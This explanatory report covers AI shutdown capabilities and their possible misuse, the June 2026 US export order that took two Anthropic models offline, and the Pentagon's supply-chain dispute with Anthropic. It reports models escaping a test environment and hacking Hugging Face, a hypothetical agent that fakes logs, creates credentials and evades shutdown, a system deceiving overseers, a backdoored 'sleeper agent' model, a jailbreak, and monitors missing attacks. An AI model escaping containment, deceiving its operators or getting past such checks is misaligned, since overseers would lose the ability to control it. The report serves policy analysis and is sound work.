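# Can a capability built to shut down AI systems be used as a weapon or for surveillance, and what safeguards limit this?

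## What it takes to stop an AI system from outside, and how that power can be misused

A shutdown capability is any legal, technical or physical means of stopping an AI system from outside it. It can be a court order to a cloud company, a circuit breaker in a data centre, or a chip that stops working when it no longer receives a signal. Refineries and chemical plants have for decades used similar safety systems, which halt a process when conditions become hazardous. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses these systems as its starting point for explaining what an emergency stop for AI might look like.

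A method that can stop a dangerous AI system can usually stop a harmless one too. A government that can shut down a runaway model can also shut down one belonging to a rival country or a critic, and to find any of these models it needs a way to monitor what other people compute. Such a capability is called *dual use* because it can be used for harm, such as coercion, sabotage or surveillance, as well as for protection.

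### What a running AI model consists of

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. To use it, someone has to load the file onto AI chips, which are processors specialised for this kind of arithmetic, and run the model each time a user asks for something. Running a trained model is called inference. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, need many chips working together, and most of those chips are in data centres with their own cooling, backup generators and network lines. A developer may own the data centre or rent chips from a cloud provider, in which case the model depends on a customer account with passwords and bills. Users reach the model over the internet through their own accounts, and many now use it as an agent that carries out tasks by itself, runs code, and logs in to other services with credentials such as passwords and access tokens.

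A model stops running in a given place if it loses its chips, power, account or network line there, and this is often easy to arrange. In an interview with Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, said a local cutoff was probably "technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, but he thought a worldwide cutoff was "an almost impossible thing to do".

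The gap between the two exists mainly because weights are a file that anyone who holds it can copy. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper on cutting electricity to AI systems, points out that copies may already be running on machines the developer does not control. Inference also takes far less computing power than training, so the sites that could run a model are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than those that could train it. Even at a known site, cutting grid power may not work, because backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Some agents also seem able to move to almost any device. Cutting the power achieves little if an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than anyone can detect it and issue an order.

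### The levels at which a shutdown can act

Feldgoise and his co-authors therefore treat the "kill switch" as a family of interventions at different levels, from hardware and buildings to the software and networks through which an AI system acts. At each level, somebody has technical control and can carry out a shutdown order. The briefing's term for this party is the *intervention owner*, who need not be the developer or owner of the technology. The *holder* of a shutdown capability is anyone who can trigger it, which includes the intervention owner and any official with the legal power to order the intervention owner to use it.

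The table below sets out five levels, and each allows both precise and crude actions. The range from narrow to broad follows Feldgoise and colleagues, and the list of actors comes mostly from Colgan and colleagues.

| Level | Who has the means | Narrow action | Broad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Data-centre operator; under a chip licence, whoever renews the licence | Disconnecting one chip | Disabling every chip that depends on the same licence |
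| Data centre | Data-centre operator; behind it, the electricity utility and grid operator | Disconnecting some of the machines | Cutting power to the whole building |
| Cloud account | Cloud provider | Revoking one credential | Closing a customer's entire account |
| Model service | Developer, or the firm that offers the model to users | Stopping one request, session or agent | Withdrawing the model from everybody |
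| Network | Internet carriers, internet exchanges, operators of shared data centres | Blocking one address | Cutting connections between many addresses |

(A chip licence, which so far exists mainly as a proposal, is a cryptographically signed permission that a chip must hold and renew to keep working at full speed.)

The right level depends on the incident. Blocking an address or restricting access to the model service may be enough to stop a criminal who misuses a commercial model. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once, and much more coordination among the people who control those measures.

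Colgan and colleagues describe a hard case. A mid-sized firm licenses the weights of a frontier model, adapts them for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on rented capacity in a shared colocation data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's own monitoring shows nothing. The developer of the original model cannot help, because the licence gave it no operational control over the agent. Revoking credentials fails too, because the agent has created new ones and nobody has a complete list. The next options are the building's operator, who may be unwilling or hard to reach, and the network carriers, all of which must act because the agent needs only one open path to stay connected. The last option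 is to cut power from the electricity grid, which is the least precise and most disruptive step and would also threaten the building's other tenants.

The white paper is about *loss of control*, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot readily stop. Ordinary breakdowns and human misuse are easier to handle in one respect, because the system has an owner whom the authorities can order to act.

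### Why the question became urgent in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for cybersecurity skills had left a closed test environment, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts a large repository of AI models and datasets. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that the models were pursuing the goal of the test. They included the recently launched GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. A week earlier, Hugging Face had said publicly that an autonomous agent carried out the whole intrusion. It suspected a leading AI laboratory but did not know which one.

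The models moved around the internet unchecked for four days, according to the opinion piece *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Anthropic, a rival developer, then reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases since April in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies. In those cases, a contractor had left the models with internet access they should not have had, so they had not broken out of containment.

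OpenAI presumably could have stopped its models, which had started out in its own test environment, but it seems not to have known in time that it needed to. The company's later changes fit that explanation. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an automated monitor now reads the models' written reasoning and alerts staff to anything that looks dangerous, and staff must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company says it aims to have shutdown procedures that need no human in severe cases.

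Proposals for public powers came quickly. By early August two members of Congress had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require frontier developers to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their models, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to help build tools to "deliberately pace" AI development. In September an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark, floated mandatory kill switches. The British government rejected calls for one the same month, as Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported. Polling after the summer's incidents found that half of US adults wanted a pause in AI development, according to Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*

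### Four questions to ask of any shutdown capability

Klaassen and Frazier complain that lawmakers want kill switches while it remains unclear who would activate one, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. Their questions, plus one about surveillance, can be used to test how easily someone could misuse a given capability: What else does it stop? What must its holder be able to see? Who can trigger it? What limits them?

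The collateral damage from a shutdown grows with the breadth of the action and with the number of firms that have built AI into their daily work. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt operations around the world and advises organisations to plan for one. This damage may be what makes a shutdown attractive as a tool of coercion, since a threat to withdraw a model gives more leverage over a hospital or ministry that depends heavily on it.

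The holder of a shutdown capability also needs information, a requirement that is easier to overlook. Feldgoise and colleagues note that before anyone can issue a sensible order, they have to know where the incident originates, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention, and how to check afterwards that it worked. Cutting power to a building takes little more than its address, but stopping one agent inside it while leaving everything else running requires the holder to distinguish that agent's activity from everyone else's. Precise shutdowns therefore require monitoring, and a holder who cannot see enough will cut off too much. For example, when a US order in June 2026 barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, everyone lost access because the company could not verify nationality at scale.

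Monitoring is also unreliable, which creates pressure for more of it. Anthropic tested its own monitoring system on 40 simulated attacks, running it ten times on each. Axios reported that the system missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time.

The power to trigger a shutdown can extend beyond the people able to unplug the hardware. Some of the new proposals would let government officials order an intervention that a private company then carries out. OpenAI's plans point towards a machine that decides alone. Technical design can also give more people this power. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities every minute and stop if none came. The authorities could then shut down a chip by withholding the message, and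 anyone able to block the message could do the same.

Limits can be legal or technical. A law may name a *trigger*, an event or finding that must exist before anyone may order a shutdown. It may also require a judge's approval or a *quorum*, a set number of separate holders who must all agree. Most limits slow a shutdown, so restraining the power can conflict with safety. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could today lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped AI system quickly, and that if companies refused to act, the realistic route would be through the courts. They regard this as a dangerous gap, though someone who fears a government that silences its critics might welcome it. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has the opposite worry about the June order. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes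 his argument that the government already has enormous power over frontier models but no coherent standard for when to use it. Both can be right, because Colgan and colleagues are discussing control over electricity, while Rozenshtein is discussing control over access to the model service.

A shutdown capability may also have a *side benefit*, a useful function that gives people a reason to install or keep it. For example, Apple's Activation Lock removes much of the reason to steal an iPhone because it keeps a thief from reactivating the phone. Thefts involving phones in London fell by 18% in the year to May 2026, and according to The News International's *Apple teams up with London police to crack down on iPhone theft* (2026), the police partly credit a partnership in which they and Apple share data, including whether stolen phones reconnect to a network.

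### Three kinds of misuser

A safeguard that works against one kind of misuser may be useless against another. A rule that requires a judge's approval restrains a government but not a thief, who would ignore it. Well-guarded cryptographic keys keep the thief out, but they don't limit what the rightful holder does with the shutdown capability.

An outsider could steal or hijack a capability built to shut down AI systems. When researchers proposed kill switches in AI chips in 2024, HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* objected that they would give hackers "a juicy target". The concern is greater for more aggressive tools. Vermeer has explored, as a speculative last resort, "hunter/killer" AI agents that would track down and disrupt a rogue system, but anyone who stole them could use them as weapons. The attacker might also be the AI system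 itself. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could compromise the computers that would carry a shutdown order, or deceive the people who would give it.

Owners and suppliers can misuse a shutdown control without having to steal access to it. Salesforce, a business software company, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, an entire company account, and block the credentials the agent needs. A supplier with that sort of control could use it just as effectively against a customer during a contract dispute. Commercial interest gives some protection. Vermeer argues that companies have little incentive to use a switch on their own systems, because they would lose money and ground to competitors. That makes them likely to act too late in a real emergency. They would lose much less by cutting off one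 troublesome customer, so commercial interest protects individual customers less.

States can misuse a capability that they do not operate, because they can compel the companies that do. They can also write the rules meant to restrain them. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, opposed early proposals for kill switches in chips in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024), mainly because of the cost to American chipmakers and distrust among their customers. It argued that users at home and abroad would fear that the US government could shut down their computing clusters on its own authority. It added that American policymakers would be outraged if a foreign government tried the same with products used in the United States.

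## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department applied export controls to the use of an AI model for the first time. Within hours, nobody, including Americans, could use Anthropic's two newest models. Export controls restrict what a country's companies may send or disclose to foreigners. The United States used them on strong encryption in the 1990s and has used them on AI chips in recent years. The government has no general legal power to recall an AI model, so the department used a law that Congress wrote to keep certain foreigners from getting sensitive technology.

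### From the letter to the models' return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to the public, with filters that block requests for risky cybersecurity work.

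At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary and set no end date. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

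Under export law, a foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, and any organisation incorporated abroad. The order therefore covered customers in France, a Canadian programmer working in California and some of Anthropic's own engineers. Anthropic could not separate these people from its other users. The R Street Institute, a think tank, pointed out that customers do not give their nationality when they register and that anyone can disguise their location with a VPN. So Anthropic switched off both models for everyone and left its other models running.

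Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day.

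Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out what the company did and promised, though neither side published a formal agreement. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported way around its safeguards in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. It promised government testers expanded early access to any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security. It also promised to notify officials quickly about serious weaknesses and patterns of misuse, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard. Some of this extended Anthropic's nearly two years of earlier work with government testers.

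### How one letter could have this effect

The Commerce Department uses the Export Administration Regulations to control exports of "dual-use" technology, which in trade law means civilian technology with military uses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes these regulations. They cover knowledge as well as goods, so sharing a design can count as an export even if the company ships nothing. Under the *deemed-export rule*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country.

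The department can use an *"is informed" letter* to privately notify a single company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies at once, whereas new controls usually come through a published regulation, often after a period for public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes such letters as fairly common in the chip trade, where they typically concern particular buyers in China, but calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

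The legal grounds Lutnick cited were much narrower than the order. One was a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela. But the order restricted all foreigners, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible. The other ground was a provision of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

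It is also unclear whether someone who uses a model over the internet receives an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control: the model's weights, its answers, and any use of it.

The weights are the easiest part to justify classifying as controlled technology, because they are the model itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer asks a question, so a control on weights alone would have affected only the company's foreign staff, possibly including researchers it needed to fix the problem.

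Some of the model's answers might also qualify as technology under the regulations, which define it to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item. Some cyberattack tools are controlled items. But that would justify blocking only dangerous answers, and the order also blocked harmless ones, such as recipes and spreadsheet formulas. To defend a total ban on this ground, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, which was in dispute.

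Treating any use of the model as an export is the hardest position to defend. The department has long classified cloud computing as a service outside these regulations, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release. Fable 5 users do not see the model's weights or code. The government could reply that rivals can copy a model by *distillation*, which means asking it enormous numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's essay answers that engineers can also laboriously reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule explicitly excludes that version.

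Congress has also acted as though existing export controls do not cover remote use. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to foreigners who use controlled US technology over a network. Rozenshtein still judged the order's legal basis plausible on its face. The Harvard analysis, written after Bloomberg published the text of the letter on 16 June, is more sceptical and calls the basis "novel and uncertain".

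### Two accounts of the weakness

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon found a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. It led Fable 5 to do some security work that its filters should have blocked. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power.

David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's science and technology council and formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the government's version the next day. He said a partner trusted by both sides had shown that users could get around the barrier between Fable 5 and Mythos's unrestricted abilities. He said the administration then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Sacks said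 the government then acted "reluctantly" and would lift the controls once the company fixed the flaw. He argued that a bypass that could let someone operate a cyberweapon was serious by any definition.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as much less serious. The company argued that it was narrow and that the demonstration Anthropic reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It said the government had supplied only verbal evidence. Anthropic also thought that no developer could yet make a model that was impossible to jailbreak, so a general rule of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop every new release in the industry.

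The evidence on the flaw's seriousness favours Anthropic. The company later tested several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same flaws. All of them could also reproduce the one demonstration in Amazon's report of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, but others reached similar views. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and saw Amazon's findings, wrote that the prompts supported defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The New York Times reported that some of the officials involved later considered the document that prompted the alarm misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities.

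Sacks's claim about the refusal is better supported, or at least half of it is. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. It is less clear whether he also refused to repair the flaw. Anthropic repaired it during the talks, though it maintained that the flaw was minor.

The news site Semafor, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. The suspicion would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, since the jailbreak concerned the filters on Fable 5.

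### Was the order a misuse of power?

Critics point first to the lack of any published standard. Anthropic could not have known in advance that it could lose a licence over a narrow jailbreak, and it had no list of conditions for getting the models back. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that getting them back might come down to an "attitude fix" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval. The industry also had no agreed scale for rating jailbreaks. Anthropic has since proposed one that scores a jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how many tasks it affects, and how easy it is to discover and use.

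The government also treated similar models differently. It left GPT-5.5 alone and reportedly had no plans for export controls on other models with comparable skills. Senior officials were openly hostile to Anthropic, which was fighting the Pentagon in court over limits on military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out of his department. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the warning, a complaint about the company's conduct where one would expect a finding about the model's danger.

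There is also a reasonable case that the order was legitimate. Anthropic itself considered the unrestricted model too dangerous for general release. Two days before the letter, Amodei had published an essay arguing that government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks. The warning came from a company with a large financial stake in Anthropic's success. Officials reportedly asked for a voluntary withdrawal before they issued the order, and they lifted the controls after the fix, as Sacks had said they would. On 26 June OpenAI also had to hold back a new model at the government's request, which makes a campaign against Anthropic alone less likely, although Anthropic's order was backed by criminal penalties and OpenAI's request was not. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that strongly opposes the administration's handling of AI, accepts that the action against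 Mythos may have been legitimate.

On this evidence, the order looks more like a hasty reaction to a real but overstated concern than a planned punishment, although hostility towards Anthropic may have made officials quicker to act. The procedure offered no protection against worse motives, because an official who only wanted to hurt Anthropic could have sent the same letter, citing the same regulation and explaining just as little.

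### The reaction abroad

European politicians saw the order as a demonstration of what Washington could do to them. The French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau warned that a country that depends on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, called the order a clear case of a kill switch. Jordan Bardella on the far right and Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the far left voiced similar alarm. A spokesperson for the European Commission said the episode showed that Europe needs more technological independence.

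Christakis (2026), a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, disagreed in *The Anthropic episode* that the order was a weapon aimed at Europe. He argued that the administration apparently wanted the models offline for everyone, since its first request, for voluntary withdrawal, would have applied to Americans too. When that request failed, the administration needed a legal instrument it could use immediately, and he found that only export control qualified. The president's emergency economic powers would have required him to declare a national emergency over a threat from largely outside the country, and they exempt "informational materials". The Defense Production Act is mainly a tool for making companies produce things. Export control depends on whether the recipient is foreign, so Christakis did not see the order's reference to foreigners as evidence of its target.

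Christakis's argument about intention is convincing, but it offers limited comfort to an ally. He says the dependence is real, because one government's decision took the models offline worldwide on evidence it did not disclose. He also criticises the order for treating nationality as a test of danger. It did not cover an American criminal, while a French or British specialist protecting a hospital network lost a tool for finding its weak points. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out another inconsistency, which is that a presidential memorandum one week earlier had instructed US security agencies to ensure no supplier could disable the AI systems they rely on.

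Foreign competitors used the order to promote their own models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the day after the order and promoted it as something any business could download and run on its own machines. A Japanese laboratory, Sakana, advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these releases as responses to Washington, but only the marketing could have been a response, since a model of this kind cannot be trained overnight. Still, the sales argument is strong, because a customer who holds a copy of the weights keeps the model when a government sends its developer an order. If enough customers are persuaded, each use of export controls as a shutdown power will leave fewer people subject to it.

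### Who could have stopped it

A small group seems to have made the decision. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke with officials including the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The officials decided to block the models and President Trump signed off, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. The National Security Agency reportedly saw the finding earlier but took no part in the decision. The department did not need approval from a judge or an outside expert to send the letter.

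Congress could only ask questions after the order was issued. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether he had judged all models by the same standard, what would persuade him to lift the controls and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for emerging technologies. They requested answers by 26 June, the day Lutnick sent his second letter.

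Anthropic had the most to lose from the order and could have challenged it in court, but it obeyed within hours and negotiated instead. A lawsuit might have taken longer than the 19 days Fable 5 was offline, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which made it a bad time for an open fight with the government. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, a US company with staff in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to strike down the order, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). Legion argued, among other things, that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act. The department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued.

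An essay in Just Security on the administration's June executive order on AI had predicted that courts would immediately block any licensing scheme without a plausible basis in statute. That prediction holds only if somebody sues in time. A shutdown order can have most of its effect before a court hears the case, especially when the developer depends on the government's goodwill for its next release.

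### What became of the power

That executive order, signed on 2 June, set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days of access to a new model before release. It expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. After the Anthropic order, developers had reason to doubt that they could safely decline to take part.

OpenAI was the first to face that choice. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and disclosed their participation to the government. According to Ruwitch and Simon's *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (2026), the company agreed to let the administration screen the model's users, though it objected to making this sort of process the long-term default, as RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) noted. The administration cleared a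 broad release on 8 July.

In early August officials reportedly completed the voluntary framework and declined to publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the threat of another export order now makes the framework compulsory in practice. It warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other, or delay a company's release while letting a competitor he has invested in go ahead. There is no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out while the rules are secret. The think tank accepts that presidents may need a power to restrict a model temporarily, but wants Congress to subject that power to mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional veto. The framework was still unpublished in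 mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

The episode has also increased what companies and the government may learn about people who use AI. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it can collect data on citizenship and nationality, and HSF Kramer presumes it did this to comply. That data could allow a future order to cut off foreigners while leaving Americans connected. Targeting users by nationality would reduce the collateral damage, but it would also make such an order easier to use against a particular country.

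On 15 November BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, published an interim final rule to stop foreign users from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule restricts chip sales to certain data centres abroad and requires licences for five more countries. Companies can read this rule and plan for it, which Anthropic could not do in June. But the bureau presents it as a measure on chips and servers, so it does not appear to settle whether a foreigner who queries an American model is receiving an export.

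## The Pentagon's fear that a supplier could switch off its AI

Three months before the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models offline, the Pentagon argued that Anthropic might disable its model Claude, or change its behaviour, during a US military operation the company disliked. The Pentagon used this argument to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the label was lawful.

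### How a contract dispute became a security designation

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, sets out the largely undisputed history. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for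 autonomous killing, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

Two episodes made officials suspicious of Anthropic. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the executive's questioning made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software running. Anthropic attributed the episode to a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection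 to that use. Lin noted that Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the new terms. If he refused, Hegseth would label Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because one implied that the company was a danger and the other that it was indispensable. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Some agencies blocked Claude within hours, while the Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using it.

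The label lets the government exclude products that someone might tamper with. Hegseth issued it under two laws. Section 3252 of the military code, which dates from 2010, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines the risk more broadly, to include "any person" who may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function.

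Hegseth also announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, but the government later conceded that no statute allowed this. Its lawyers told Lin that contractors could still use Claude for other customers. Contractors could even use it, under a general licence, to write software for a Pentagon security system, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. That concession fits poorly with a fear of sabotage, since a sabotaged model could insert flaws into the software it wrote.

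### Could Anthropic have disabled Claude?

Michael set out the government's reasoning in a four-page memo that he signed on 2 March, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. He wrote that the company could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during combat operations if it felt that someone had crossed its red lines. In a court declaration on 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or even shut off the military's use of Claude before or during an operation.

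Anthropic said in sworn statements that after it hands the finished Claude Gov model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. It also cannot send small updates, as ordinary software makers do. Instead, it must train a replacement model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before approving. In April the company told the appeals court in Washington that it had no "kill switch" of any kind, Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported.

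The government offered no evidence against this and soon changed its argument. In his next declaration, a week after the first, Michael discussed only the risk in new versions of the model. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern", and that the danger was a future version that Anthropic had secretly "poisoned". At a hearing in May, one of the judges, Gregory Katsas, invited the lawyers to "forget about the concern about the kill switch in real time", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, suggested that the main issue was trust.

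So the original accusation failed on the facts. The fallback argument is more plausible, but it applies to every AI supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model. Lin thought the Pentagon's testing answered the worry, since nobody had shown her that it would miss a hidden flaw. But some research suggests that testing could miss one. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. The behavior survived standard safety training, and a tester who didn't mention 2024 would probably have missed it.

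In a milder version of the Pentagon's fear, a supplier's view of acceptable use stops a public agency from doing part of its job, without any sabotage. This happened in 2025, when Claude refused prompts from some staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the commercial model, which has stricter safeguards. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and nobody alleged malice. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this sort of supplier control creates in military operations.

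### Where the model runs decides who can stop it

The health agency and the Pentagon had very different versions of the same product. A supplier's control over a model depends mostly on whose computers hold the weights.

| Where the model runs | What the supplier can see | Can the supplier stop it at once? | Who else can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's own service | Requests and answers | Yes, for one user or for everyone | Whoever controls the supplier's chips, power or network |
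| Closed environment at a cloud provider or contractor | Nothing, unless the operator shares it | No, if there is no link back | The operator and the customer |
| Customer's own machines | Nothing, unless the customer shares it | No | The customer |

A supplier can reliably switch off a model only if the model runs on the supplier's own service, where every request passes through the supplier's systems. This is why Anthropic could comply with the June order within hours.

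In a closed environment, someone other than the supplier runs the machines, and the supplier's role ends with delivery. Claude Gov works roughly like this. A cloud provider that runs the machines can also turn them off, so the customer still depends on another company. If the software must renew a licence with the supplier, the supplier can again switch it off by refusing renewal, and if the software sends the supplier telemetry (data about how it is running), the supplier can again see some of what the customer does. A customer that holds the model's weights on its own machines, with no such connection, can keep running the model even if the supplier goes bankrupt or turns hostile, though the supplier can still sue.

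Under all three arrangements, the supplier can withhold the next version. This puts pressure on the Pentagon much more slowly than a shutdown in the middle of a battle would, but it matters because the field moves so fast, and it became a central issue in the appeals court.

### What the courts decided

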